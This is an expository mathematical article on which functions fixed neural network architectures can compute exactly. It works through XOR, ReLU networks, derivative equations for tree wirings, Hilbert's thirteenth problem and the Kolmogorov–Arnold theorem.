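# Which functions a fixed neural network architecture can compute exactly

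## What a network architecture is and what computing a function exactly means

A feedforward neural network is a function built from many simple functions, called units. Each unit takes in some numbers, does a short calculation and passes one number on. Numbers flow only from the inputs to the output. The network's architecture is the number of units, how they are connected, and the kind of calculation each may do. The designer chooses the architecture first. Training then adjusts the numbers left free, called weights, until the network does something useful.

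A network with a fixed architecture can compute only a certain set of functions, whatever its weights, so neither more data nor better training can make it compute a function outside that set. For example, a network with one input might add up two "hinge" functions, each flat on one side of some point and sloped on the other. Its graph has at most two corners, so no choice of weights lets it compute a zigzag with three. The limits are much harder to see for larger networks, and the mathematics that describes them comes from calculus, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and the geometry of polyhedra.

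### The wiring, the weights and the map between them

Underneath every feedforward network lies a directed acyclic graph: nodes joined by arrows, with no path of arrows that leads back to its starting node. Nodes that no arrow enters are the inputs, and nodes that no arrow leaves are the outputs. All the others are hidden units. *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines an architecture as such a graph together with an activation function σ for every node. An architecture becomes a network once each arrow has a weight and each node a bias. A unit that receives the values y₁, …, yₘ then computes

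σ(w₁y₁ + … + wₘyₘ + b),

where the w's are the weights on its incoming arrows and b is its bias. Output units usually leave out σ and pass on the weighted sum itself.

Because the graph has no cycles, applying this rule one node at a time determines the function of the whole network. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) orders the nodes by the longest path that reaches them from an input, so that every unit comes after the units that feed it. Biases need no separate treatment. Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* that one can add a virtual input whose value is always 1, and the weights on its arrows then act as the biases.

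Most architectures are organized in layers. In the standard definition, used in Petersen and Zech's *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), each hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies σ to every coordinate. Their sample network has three inputs, three hidden layers of four, three and four units, and two outputs. Its width, the size of its largest hidden layer, is four. If every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, the network has 16 + 15 + 16 + 10 = 57 adjustable weights and biases. Removing connections is equivalent to fixing their weights at zero. Some architectures also have skip connections, which bypass a layer.

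Petersen and Zech define depth as the number of hidden layers. Other authors also count the output layer, so for them a network with k hidden layers has depth k + 1.

A fixed architecture gives one function f_w for each list w of its weights and biases. The parameter map takes w to f_w. Its image, the set of all functions f_w as w ranges over all lists of real numbers, is the function class of the architecture. *Algebraic geometry of rational neural networks* (2025) calls this set the neuromanifold. In the sample network above, the parameter map sends a 57-dimensional space into the infinite-dimensional space of continuous functions from three variables to two, so most of those functions must be missing from the function class.

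Different weights often give the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their arrows, leaves the function unchanged. Some activations also allow continuous changes to the weights that preserve the function. Nurisso and colleagues describe one such change for ReLU networks, in which everything that enters a hidden unit is multiplied by a positive number α and everything that leaves it is divided by α. The function can therefore vary in fewer independent ways than there are weights.

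### Units that compute anything, and units that apply an activation to a weighted sum

Suppose a network has three inputs, x, y and z, and two units. The first unit takes x and y, and the second takes z and the first unit's output. What this network can compute depends on which functions each unit can compute. Filom, Kording and Farhoodi (2020) study two cases in *PDE Constraints on Smooth Hierarchical Functions Computed by Neural Networks*.

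In one case a unit may apply any smooth function to its inputs, meaning one with derivatives of every order. The network then computes exactly the functions of the form g(f(x, y), z) with f and g smooth. Mathematicians call such nested functions superpositions. The only restriction comes from the wiring, since x and y can affect the output only through the single number f(x, y). Filom and colleagues show that no smooth f and g produce the function xyz + x + y + z. Without the smoothness requirement, the wiring would exclude nothing, because a discontinuous f can encode x and y in a single number from which g can recover both.

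In the other case a unit first forms a weighted sum and then applies a function of one variable. The same wiring now gives

g(w₃f(w₁x + w₂y + b₁) + w₄z + b₂),

which is a smaller class. The function xy + z shows the difference. It has the general form, with f(x, y) = xy and g(u, z) = u + z. But hold z fixed, and any function of the weighted-sum form stays constant along all the parallel lines on which w₁x + w₂y keeps its value. The product xy has hyperbolas for its level curves, so no weights and no activations make it fit.

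Filom and colleagues let the activation vary from unit to unit, but most other work fixes one activation for all hidden units. Common choices are the threshold function (1 if t ≥ 0, otherwise 0), the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), a polynomial such as t², and ReLU. With an affine activation, of the form at + c, extra layers would add nothing, because affine functions of affine functions are affine.

### ReLU and piecewise linear functions

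ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, t). It returns 0 for negative t and t itself otherwise. Two ReLU units in one hidden layer compute the absolute value exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A network with one hidden layer of two ReLU units can compute |x| exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The weights into the hidden layer are 1 and −1, the weights out of it are both 1, and all biases are 0. At x = 3 the hidden units return 3 and 0, at x = −3 they return 0 and 3, and the output unit adds the two to get 3 in both cases. The larger of two numbers is max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x). A strictly layered network has no direct connection from input to output, so it has to compute the first term as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for a total of three hidden units.

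Every ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, which here means a function that is continuous, and affine on each cell of a finite division of the input space into polyhedra. Conversely, every piecewise linear function can be computed by some ReLU network. *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that two hidden layers are enough when width is unlimited.

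Saying that some ReLU network computes a function is much weaker than saying that a particular architecture can compute it. The function ||x| − 1| has a W-shaped graph with corners at −1, 0 and 1. A network with one hidden layer of two ReLU units cannot compute it, because the graph of such a network has at most two corners. Adding a second hidden layer of two units makes it possible, since the first layer can be used to compute |x| and the second to compute the absolute value of |x| − 1.

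### XOR and the single threshold unit

A single-layer threshold network cannot compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made the limits of these networks famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and XOR has since been the standard example of a function that an architecture cannot compute.

A single threshold unit returns 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR it would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each input:

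- (0, 0) must give 0, so b < 0
- (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b < 0
- (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ + b ≥ 0
- (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ + b ≥ 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. These contradict each other, so no weights work.

The course chapter *The XOR Problem* gives both an algebraic and a geometric proof that a single threshold unit cannot compute XOR. The geometric proof uses the fact that a threshold unit splits the plane along a straight line. To compute XOR, the unit would need (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the 0 side, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the 1 side. The segment joining each pair would then lie entirely on that pair's side. But the two segments cross at (½, ½), which cannot lie on both sides.

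A network with two hidden threshold units can compute XOR. The first hidden unit returns 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0, which is OR, and the second returns 1 when −x₁ − x₂ + 1.5 ≥ 0, which is NAND ("not both"). The output unit returns 1 when the sum of their values minus 1.5 is at least 0, which happens only if both returned 1.

The OR unit returns 0 on (0, 0) and the NAND unit returns 0 on (1, 1), so the network outputs 0 on both inputs. On (0, 1) and (1, 0), both hidden units return 1 and the network outputs 1, which matches XOR.

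The hidden layer maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, (1, 1), and a single straight line then separates the two kinds of input.

A layered network with one hidden unit cannot compute XOR, as a companion chapter, *Breaking Through*, notes. Its output unit receives a single 0 or 1, so it can only copy that value, reverse it or output a constant, and a lone threshold unit can already compute each of these results on the four inputs. One hidden unit is enough if skip connections also feed x₁ and x₂ directly to the output unit. Let h be 1 when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 and 0 otherwise, and let the output unit return 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 2h − 0.5 ≥ 0. This network has the same number and type of units as the layered one, with only two connections added.

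ReLU units can also compute XOR, which equals |x₁ − x₂| = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) on the four binary inputs. This counts as exact computation because exactness is defined relative to a stated domain. The network must equal the target at every point of that domain, but its values elsewhere don't matter. Whether a network can compute a function exactly can therefore depend on the domain. For example, a ReLU network can compute x² on the two points 0 and 1, where x² equals x, but not on the whole interval from 0 to 1, because ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions and no part of a parabola is straight.

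### Why the universal approximation theorem does not settle the question

Introductions to neural networks often state that a network with one hidden layer can represent any continuous function. The theorem behind that claim is about approximation. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, considered sums of the form

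v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₖσ(wₖ·x + bₖ),

where σ may be any piecewise continuous function that stays bounded on bounded intervals. They asked when such sums come within any chosen error ε > 0 of any continuous function, everywhere on any closed and bounded region. The answer is: exactly when σ is not a polynomial.

If σ is a polynomial of degree m, every such sum is a polynomial of degree at most m, however many units it has. Conversely, suppose σ is smooth and not a polynomial. Differences of σ(wx + b) for nearby values of w give, in the limit, every power of x, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval. The biases are essential in general. With σ = sin and no biases, all the sums are odd functions, and Leshno and colleagues note that none of them comes close to cos x on the interval from −1 to 1.

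The number of units k is not fixed in this theorem. It may depend on the target function and on ε. The parabola shows what that means in practice. On the interval from 0 to 1, the network

(1/n)·ReLU(x) + (2/n)·[ReLU(x − 1/n) + … + ReLU(x − (n−1)/n)]

joins n + 1 evenly spaced points of the graph of x² by straight segments. Its largest error is 1/(4n²). Five hidden units bring the error down to 0.01, fifty to 0.0001 and five hundred to 0.000001. Each of these is a different architecture, and the error never reaches zero.

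An exercise in Petersen and Zech's book shows the difference between approximating a function and computing it exactly. By the universal approximation theorem, sigmoid networks and ReLU networks can each approximate every continuous function on a bounded region, but the only functions on the whole input space that both can compute exactly are constants. A sigmoid network computes a smooth, bounded function and a ReLU network computes a piecewise linear one, and a function with all three properties must be constant.

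Once the architecture is fixed, even approximation error usually has a positive lower bound. Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022) proved this in *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* for activations made of finitely many polynomial pieces, such as ReLU. For rich families of targets, such as all functions that obey a given smoothness bound, the worst error stays above a positive quantity that depends on the numbers of weights and layers. The restriction on the activation is needed, because *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks* (2018) reports that Guliyev and Ismailov constructed a computable activation with which two hidden layers, with 3d + 2 units in total, can approximate every continuous function of d variables to any accuracy.

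A fixed width with ordinary activations can also be enough to approximate particular functions to any accuracy. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (Chong, 2020) shows that the number of hidden units needed to approximate a polynomial to within ε depends on its degree and number of variables, not on ε. With a smooth activation such as the sigmoid, three units are enough to approximate x² for any ε, but some weights grow without limit as ε shrinks, and the network never computes x² exactly.

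### What a description of a function class can look like

A complete answer for an architecture would be a membership test, a procedure that takes a function and decides whether some choice of weights produces it. Such a test exists for a single threshold unit with binary inputs. It consists of writing one inequality for each combination of input values, as for XOR, and checking whether the inequalities have a common solution.

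For smooth units, the natural tests are equations and inequalities between derivatives. Filom and colleagues give an example from physics. One hidden layer of two units can compute functions of the form f(x + ct) + g(x − ct). These functions solve the wave equation, so their second derivative in t is c² times their second derivative in x. The ratio of the two derivatives must therefore be constant (an equation) and cannot be negative (an inequality), and neither condition involves the weights.

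Other descriptions measure the size of the class. When the inputs take finitely many values, the size is the number of functions in the class. A threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 functions from two binary inputs to one binary output, all except XOR and its negation. When the weights vary continuously, dimension measures the size instead. The function v·ReLU(wx + b) has three adjustable numbers, but the dimension is two because of the rescaling by α. Only the position of the corner and the slope of the non-flat side matter independently.

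Finally, a class can be described by listing functions that the architecture cannot compute, such as XOR for the single threshold unit or xyz + x + y + z for the two smooth units. These descriptions differ in strength. An equation that holds for every function in the class excludes any function that violates it, but a function outside the class may also satisfy it. The dimension of the class, or the number of functions in it, does not determine whether the architecture can compute a particular function. But if that dimension or number is smaller than that of the space of candidates, there must be functions the architecture cannot compute, even if no one has found one yet.

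## How wiring limits a network whose units may compute any smooth function

The two-unit network from earlier computes F(x, y, z) = g(f(x, y), z), where f and g are smooth. Its wiring restricts what F can be, and we can use calculus to write that restriction as an equation that F must satisfy.

### An equation without f and g

Write F_x for the derivative of F with respect to x, with y and z held fixed, and F_xz for the derivative of F_x with respect to z. By the chain rule,

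F_x = g_u · f_x and F_y = g_u · f_y,

where g_u is the derivative of g in its first argument. Where F_x is not zero, division cancels g_u:

F_y / F_x = f_y / f_x.

The right-hand side contains no z, so F_y/F_x cannot depend on z either. This ratio is a kind of exchange rate, the amount by which x must fall to offset a small rise in y. In this network the rate may vary with x and y, but it has to be the same for every z. Setting its derivative in z to zero and clearing the denominator gives

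F_yz · F_x = F_xz · F_y.

The equation no longer contains f or g, so anyone with a formula for F can check it. For example, if F = xyz + x + y + z, then F_x = yz + 1, F_y = xz + 1, F_yz = x and F_xz = y. The left side is xyz + x and the right side is xyz + y, which are equal only where x = y. So no smooth f and g produce this function, even on a tiny region. Rearranging the inputs doesn't help, because F is symmetric in x, y and z.

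The length of a formula is a poor guide to whether a given wiring can compute it. The network can compute xyz as (xy)z, and x + y + z as (x + y) + z, but it cannot compute their sum. The function xy + yz + zx does not satisfy the equation either, but adding it to xyz + x + y + z gives (1 + x)(1 + y)(1 + z) − 1, which the network can compute.

### From the equation back to the network

Filom and colleagues also run the derivation backwards. Suppose F is smooth, satisfies the equation near some point, and has F_x ≠ 0 there.

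1. The ratio F_y/F_x depends only on x and y.
2. Some smooth f(x, y), defined near the point, has exactly this ratio of derivatives. Finding it amounts to solving an ordinary differential equation for its level curves.
3. The gradient of F is then a combination of the gradients of f and z, so F does not change, to first order, along any direction in which f and z stay constant.
4. By the implicit function theorem, F is a function of f and z near the point. That function is g.

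*On Functions Computed on Trees* (Farhoodi, Filom and colleagues, 2019) gives a more concrete recipe for analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. Near the origin, f can be F with z set to 0. For F = (1 + x)(1 + y)(1 + z) − 1, this gives f = x + y + xy, and F = f · (1 + z) + z.

The condition on the derivative matters for smooth functions that are not analytic. Let ρ(z) be e^(−1/z) for positive z and 0 otherwise, and let

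F(x, y, z) = xρ(z) + yρ(−z).

This function depends only on x when z is positive and only on y when z is negative. It satisfies the equation everywhere because each side always has a factor of zero. But F can't be written as g(f(x, y), z) near the origin. If it could, the value of f would determine both x (take z slightly positive) and y (take z slightly negative), so f would map a square into the line without repeating a value, which no continuous function can do. The equation fails to rule out F because F_x and F_y both vanish at z = 0, so it doesn't relate the exchange rate for z > 0 to the rate for z < 0. Farhoodi and colleagues give a stronger equation that compares derivatives at two different values of z, and F violates it.

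The conclusion also holds only locally. For example, a function on the plane without the half-line x ≥ 0, y = 0 can equal 0 for x ≤ 0, e^(−1/x) for x > 0 and y > 0, and −e^(−1/x) for x > 0 and y < 0. Its derivative in y is zero everywhere, so near each point it depends on x alone. But it is not a function of x alone on the whole domain, because at x = 1 it takes two different values. Neither problem arises for polynomials. Farhoodi and colleagues prove that a polynomial satisfying the equation has the form g(f(x, y), z) on the whole space.

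### Trees with any number of inputs

An architecture is a tree if every input and every hidden unit feeds exactly one unit. The inputs are its leaves, and a unit together with everything below it forms a subtree. Farhoodi and colleagues characterize the functions of such networks. Whenever a subtree contains the leaves xᵢ and xⱼ but not the leaf xₖ, every smooth function F of the network satisfies

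F_xᵢxₖ · F_xⱼ = F_xⱼxₖ · F_xᵢ.

The reason is the same as before. If all inputs except these three are fixed, only a single number can carry information about xᵢ and xⱼ to the point where the network combines them with xₖ.

Conversely, these equations are enough for the tree to compute F near a given point if F has a non-zero derivative there with respect to at least one leaf in each group that enters the same unit. Farhoodi and colleagues proved this for analytic functions and units with two inputs. Filom and colleagues extended it to smooth functions and units with any number of inputs.

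The proof for two-input units shrinks the tree step by step. If an input xₙ enters the output unit directly, the equations make F a function of xₙ and of the slice of F on which xₙ = 0. That slice has one fewer input and satisfies the equations of the smaller tree. If no input enters the output unit directly, the proof sets all inputs outside one of the two main subtrees to zero. The resulting slice then replaces that subtree as a single new input. Repeating these steps on what remains yields a function for every unit.

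In a tree of two-input units, any three inputs give exactly one equation, because exactly one of them lies outside a subtree that contains the other two. Ten inputs therefore give 120 equations, but many are redundant. If F depends on all n inputs, (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 of the equations imply the rest. For ten inputs, that is 36 equations.

Different trees on the same inputs also have different function classes. A tree can compute (xᵢ + xⱼ)xₖ only if some subtree contains xᵢ and xⱼ but not xₖ. Checking whether a tree can compute this function for every choice of three inputs is therefore enough to reconstruct it.

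### Two trees on four inputs

A tree of two-input units with four inputs can have two shapes. A chain computes g(h(f(x, y), z), w), adding one input at each step after the first. A balanced tree computes g(f(x, y), h(z, w)), combining the inputs in pairs.

| Inputs compared | Chain | Balanced tree |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | F_xz · F_y = F_yz · F_x | F_xz · F_y = F_yz · F_x |
| x, y, w | F_xw · F_y = F_yw · F_x | F_xw · F_y = F_yw · F_x |
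| x, z, w | F_zw · F_x = F_xw · F_z | F_xz · F_w = F_xw · F_z |
| y, z, w | F_zw · F_y = F_yw · F_z | F_yz · F_w = F_yw · F_z |

The two trees agree in the top two rows because both combine x and y first. They differ in the bottom two rows because the chain adds w last, while the balanced tree combines z and w with each other.

Neither tree can compute every function the other can, even though they have the same number of units and each imposes three independent equations. The balanced tree computes xy + zw, but the chain cannot, because the third row requires F_zw · F_x to equal F_xw · F_z, and for this function they are y and 0. The chain computes (xy + z)w, but the balanced tree cannot, because it requires F_xz · F_w to equal F_xw · F_z, and here they are 0 and yw. To count the equations, assume no first derivative is zero and write R_ab for F_ab/(F_a · F_b). The chain then requires R_xz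 = R_yz and R_xw = R_yw = R_zw, and the balanced tree requires R_xz = R_yz = R_xw = R_yw.

### Inputs that enter more than once

In most networks an input feeds several units, and the equations become harder to find. The smallest case is

F(x, y, z) = g(f(x, y), h(x, z)),

where x enters both hidden units. The chain rule now gives F_x two terms, one for each route from x to the output. Dividing out the derivatives of g leaves

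F_x = A(x, y) · F_y + B(x, z) · F_z,

with A = f_x/f_y and B = h_x/h_z. The functions A and B are unknown. All one knows is that A does not depend on z and B does not depend on y.

Differentiating repeatedly in y and z eliminates A and B. Taking all derivatives up to order n gives (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 relations in 2(n + 1) unknowns, which are A, B and their derivatives. At order three there are ten relations and eight unknowns, so F's derivatives must satisfy some equation. Farhoodi and colleagues found one such equation, which sets the determinant of a seven-by-seven matrix of derivatives to zero. Every function this network can compute satisfies the equation, but so do some functions it can't compute.

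Filom and colleagues later obtained equations that are also sufficient. They differentiate the relation in y, in z and in both, which together with the original relation gives four linear equations for A, B, A_y and B_z. If this system has a nonzero determinant, it can be solved for A and B in terms of F. Requiring that A not depend on z and B not depend on y then gives two fourth-order differential equations for F, and a function that satisfies them has the desired form near the point.

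The function xy + yz + zx shows why the determinant must not vanish. For this function it is zero everywhere, so both fourth-order equations hold trivially. The function also satisfies the seven-by-seven equation. Yet the network cannot compute it, and a short calculation proves this for smooth units. The relation for F_x reads

y + z = A(x, y) · (x + z) + B(x, z) · (x + y).

Divide by (x + y)(x + z). The right side becomes a function of x and y plus a function of x and z, so differentiating it in y and then in z gives 0. The left side becomes

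1/(x + y) + 1/(x + z) − 2x/((x + y)(x + z)),

and the same two differentiations give −2x/((x + y)²(x + z)²), which is not zero unless x is. Filom and colleagues note that even continuous units cannot compute this function with this wiring.

With another hidden layer, the network can compute xy + yz + zx. Kodama (2011) observes that this function equals x(y + z) + yz, so two-input units can compute y + z and yz in one layer, multiply y + z by x in the next, and add yz at the output.

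### Unfolding a network into a tree

We can unfold any feedforward network with one output into a tree by giving each unit its own copy of every node that feeds it, along with everything below that node. Each node of the tree then corresponds to one path from a node of the original network to the output. The network for g(f(x, y), h(x, z)) has three inputs, and its tree has four leaves, two of them labelled x.

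The tree can be much larger than the network. In Petersen and Zech's sample network, 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 144 paths lead from the inputs through the three hidden layers to each output, so each output's tree has 144 leaves.

Copies of a unit from the original network must all compute the same function, whereas the units in a tree with free functions may all compute different ones. The tree can therefore compute everything the network can, and possibly more. Every function the network computes satisfies the tree's equations, but the network may be unable to compute some functions that satisfy them. Farhoodi and colleagues left open whether finitely many differential equations characterize the analytic functions of every architecture, and the later work on equations for arbitrary wiring starts from this question.

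### Hilbert's thirteenth problem and continuous units

These equations all need derivatives, but small networks remain limited even if their units only have to be continuous. Farhoodi and colleagues prove that F(x, y, z) = xyz + x + y + z cannot be written as g(f(x, y), h(x, z)) on the whole space with continuous f, g and h. When y = −1/x, the terms xyz and z cancel, so F equals x − 1/x whatever z is. Changing z still moves h(x, z) through an interval, so g must stay constant as its second argument moves through that interval. If f(x, −1/x) varies with x, these intervals fill out a region where g does not depend on its second argument. F would then not depend on z there, but it does. If f(x, −1/x) stays constant while x varies a little, the intervals for nearby values of x overlap. At a point in the overlap, g would have to equal x − 1/x for two different nearby values of x, which is impossible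 because x − 1/x is increasing there.

Larger networks behave quite differently. The question goes back to David Hilbert's list of problems from 1900. A change of variable reduces the general equation of degree n, for n above 4, to one with n − 4 coefficients. Degree seven is the first case with three:

x⁷ + ax³ + bx² + cx + 1 = 0.

In his thirteenth problem, Hilbert asked for a proof that nesting continuous functions of two variables cannot express the root x of x⁷ + ax³ + bx² + cx + 1 = 0 in terms of a, b and c. In network terms, he expected that no architecture of continuous two-input units could compute x from a, b and c.

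Hilbert was wrong, as Morris (2021) recounts in *Hilbert 13*. In 1956 Andrey Kolmogorov showed that every continuous function, of any number of variables, can be built from continuous functions of three variables. In 1957 his student Vladimir Arnold, then 19, reduced the three variables to two. Soon afterwards Kolmogorov showed that continuous functions of one variable, together with addition, are enough.

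In a later, sharper form, the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem provides numbers λ₁, …, λₙ and continuous functions φ₁, …, φ₂ₙ₊₁ such that every continuous F on the unit cube has the form

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = g(s₁) + … + g(s₂ₙ₊₁), where sₖ = λ₁φₖ(x₁) + … + λₙφₖ(xₙ),

for some continuous g. The λ's and φ's do not depend on F. Only g does. Kolmogorov's original version allowed a different outer function in each of the 2n + 1 terms, and according to *Geometric Kolmogorov-Arnold Superposition Theorem* (2025), George Lorentz reduced them to one in 1962. The number of terms, 2n + 1, is the smallest that works for every F. *On Hilbert's 13th Problem* (2009) extends the theorem from the cube to all real inputs.

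For three inputs, this network is a tree with 21 units in its first hidden layer and seven in its second, and each input enters the tree seven times. The wiring, the weights and the first layer are fixed, so we only have to change the function g to compute any continuous function on the cube.

The proof that Morris presents shows how this is possible for two inputs, where there are five terms. For each k from 1 to 5, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into short pieces separated by gaps, and let φₖ take a different constant rational value on each piece. Place the gaps so that any number falls into a gap for at most one k. If λ is irrational, the sum φₖ(x) + λφₖ(y) takes a different value on each small square formed by a piece for x and a piece for y, so g can be set separately for each square. Suppose F lies between −1 and 1. Let g be 1/7 at a square's value if F is positive on that square,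 and −1/7 if F is negative. Every point lies in a square for at least three of the five k, so at least three terms have the right sign, and the sum differs from F by less than 7/8.

Repeating the procedure on the error shrinks it geometrically. A further argument shows that the same φ's work for every F, though with a slightly weaker factor of 8/9 per round. Twenty rounds bring the error below a tenth, and the infinite sum of all the corrections to g makes the representation exact. This is a continuous version of packing x and y into one number, using five overlapping functions together because any single continuous function gives some different pairs (x, y) the same value.

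Arnold also showed that every continuous function of three variables is a sum of nine functions of the form g(f(x, y), z). Nine copies of the network at the start of this section, with their outputs added, can therefore compute any such function. These theorems settle the continuous form of Hilbert's problem. The form that allows only algebraic functions was still open when *On Hilbert's thirteenth problem and related questions* (Vitushkin, 2004) surveyed the field.

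### Why differentiable units bring the limit back

Arnold's nine terms generally need units that are not differentiable. Anatoliy Vitushkin proved in 1954 that for every k ≥ 1, some functions of three variables with k continuous derivatives cannot be written as a sum of any number of terms g(f(x, y), z) in which f and g also have k continuous derivatives.

His result holds because, in a precise sense, there are far more functions of three variables than of two. *Metric entropy of the space of holomorphic functions* (2026) recounts how Kolmogorov later simplified part of the proof by measuring the size of a family of functions by its ε-entropy. This is the logarithm of the smallest number of functions needed for every member of the family to be within ε of at least one of them.

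Suppose the values and first derivatives of functions on the unit cube stay below a fixed bound. The cube divides into about (1/ε)³ small cubes of side about ε. On each small cube, a function can have a bump of height about ε, pointing up or down independently of the others, so the ε-entropy is of order (1/ε)³. For functions of two variables, it is only of order (1/ε)².

Suppose a network has N two-input units whose functions have bounded derivatives. Changing each unit's function by at most ε changes the output by at most Cε, where C depends on the wiring and the bound but not on ε. Approximating the units' functions is therefore enough to approximate every function the network can compute, so the entropy of this class is at most of order N · (1/ε)². At ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the entropy is at most 10⁸ for a hundred units, compared with 10⁹ for the functions of three variables. For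 any fixed N, the network's entropy is below that of the three-variable functions once ε is small enough, so the network cannot compute all of them.

Continuously differentiable units have no common bound on their derivatives, but we can group networks by whether their units' derivatives are bounded by 1, 2, 3 and so on. For a given architecture, each bound gives a class of functions too thin to contain any ball in the space of continuously differentiable functions, and by the Baire category theorem countably many such classes cannot fill the space. There are only countably many finite architectures, so some continuously differentiable function of three variables cannot be computed by any network of continuously differentiable two-input units. With k derivatives, the exponents become 3/k and 2/k, and the comparison gives the same result.

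The argument fails for units that are only continuous, because no constant C exists for them. An outer function g in the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem can turn tiny differences between addresses into large differences in output.

The counting argument proves that some functions cannot be computed without identifying one. The equation for g(f(x, y), z) gives a specific example, because xyz + x + y + z does not satisfy it. Only particular small wirings fail to compute that polynomial. Skopenkov (2010), in *Basic embeddings and Hilbert's 13th problem*, points out that polynomials are superpositions of constants, addition and multiplication, so each can be computed by some network of two-input smooth units.

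Analytic functions in general are harder to exclude by counting, because their ε-entropy grows only like a power of log(1/ε), far more slowly than that of continuously differentiable functions of even one variable. Still, Vitushkin (1964), in *A proof of the existence of analytic functions of several variables*, showed that some analytic functions cannot be represented by linear superpositions of continuously differentiable functions of fewer variables. Linear superpositions are sums like Kolmogorov's, in which the inner functions are fixed in advance and only the outer ones depend on the target.

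The inner functions φₖ can come close to being differentiable. Morris reports that they can be chosen so that φₖ(x) and φₖ(y) never differ by more than x and y do. But according to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), Actor and Knepley proved that they cannot have continuous derivatives, because such functions cannot keep the addresses of different small cubes apart as Kolmogorov's construction requires.

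## Differential equations that every function of a smooth network satisfies

The equations for trees came from calculations with particular wirings. Filom and colleagues went further and proved that equations of this kind exist for almost every smooth network, including many for which nobody has written them down. They have two theorems:

- If every unit applies a smooth function to fewer numbers than the network has inputs, then all functions F of the architecture satisfy some fixed polynomial equation in the partial derivatives of F.
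- The same holds for smooth activations applied to weighted sums, even in a fully connected network, as long as it has at least two inputs.

The equation depends only on the wiring, not on the weights or on the functions inside the units. The condition on free units is necessary because a unit that may apply any smooth function to all the inputs can compute every smooth function by itself.

### Counting derivatives and unknowns

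To prove the theorem for free units, fix a point and apply the chain rule repeatedly. For F = g(f(x, y), z) this gives, among others,

F_x = g_u · f_x, F_xz = g_uz · f_x and F_xx = g_uu · f_x² + g_u · f_xx.

Every derivative of F at the point is a polynomial in the derivatives of f and g. Treat the latter as unknowns and count both sides. Write C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from m. A function of n variables has C(r+n, n) − 1 partial derivatives of orders 1 to r. If each of N units receives at most n − 1 numbers, the unit functions together have at most N · [C(r+n−1, n−1) − 1] derivatives of these orders. The left side of

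C(r+n, n) − 1 > N · [C(r+n−1, n−1) − 1]

grows like rⁿ and the right side like rⁿ⁻¹, so the inequality holds once r is large enough.

When there are more polynomials than unknowns, the polynomials must satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, p = t² and q = t³ satisfy p³ = q². In general, given m polynomials in k unknowns, with k < m, the number of products of at most D of them (repeats allowed) grows like Dᵐ. Each product is a polynomial in the k unknowns whose degree is at most a constant times D, and the space of such polynomials has a dimension that grows only like Dᵏ. For large D there are more products than dimensions, so some nontrivial linear combination of the products is identically zero, and this identity is the differential equation.

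The derivatives of a smooth function at a point can take any values, so some polynomial of degree at most r violates the equation. Every architecture of this kind therefore fails to compute some polynomial, although for each polynomial there is a network of two-input units that computes it. According to *Two fixed functions can approximate any continuous function* (2026), Hilbert expected some continuous functions to have a "genuinely multivariate character". For a fixed smooth architecture, the polynomials it fails to compute have this character.

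For F = g(f(x, y), z), with n = 3 and N = 2, the count first guarantees an equation at r = 3, yet F satisfies the second-order equation F_yz · F_x = F_xz · F_y. The count misses this equation because f and g are not unique. Replacing f by φ(f), and g(u, z) by g(φ⁻¹(u), z), leaves F unchanged for every smooth φ with a smooth inverse. The r derivatives of φ up to order r make r of the unknowns redundant.

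| Order r | Derivatives of F | Unknowns | Unknowns without the redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 19 | 18 | 15 |

At order two, nine derivatives depend on eight independent quantities, so they satisfy exactly one equation. At order three there are four equations, the original and its derivatives in x, y and z.

### The count for weighted sums

An activation has only one argument, so it has just r derivatives of orders 1 to r, however many numbers the unit receives. The weights are further unknowns. With N units and E connections, the inequality becomes

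C(r+n, n) − 1 > rN + E.

Biases do not add to the count because they only shift the point at which we differentiate each activation. For n ≥ 2, the left side grows at least like r² and the right side only like r, so the left side is larger for large enough r, even when the network is fully connected.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and an output unit with its own activation has three units and six connections. At r = 5 there are 20 derivatives and 21 unknowns, and at r = 6 there are 27 and 24, so the count gives an equation of order six. This again overstates the order needed, because rescaling the weights and activations removes five unknowns. That leaves 13 unknowns at r = 4, where F has 14 derivatives, so an equation of order four already exists.

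With one input the count never succeeds, and it shouldn't, because a single unit with a free activation can then compute any smooth function. Fixing the activation changes this. The sigmoid satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so all its derivatives are polynomials in σ itself. A single unit F = σ(wx + b) has F′ = wF(1 − F), and eliminating w gives

F(1 − F) · F″ = (1 − 2F) · (F′)².

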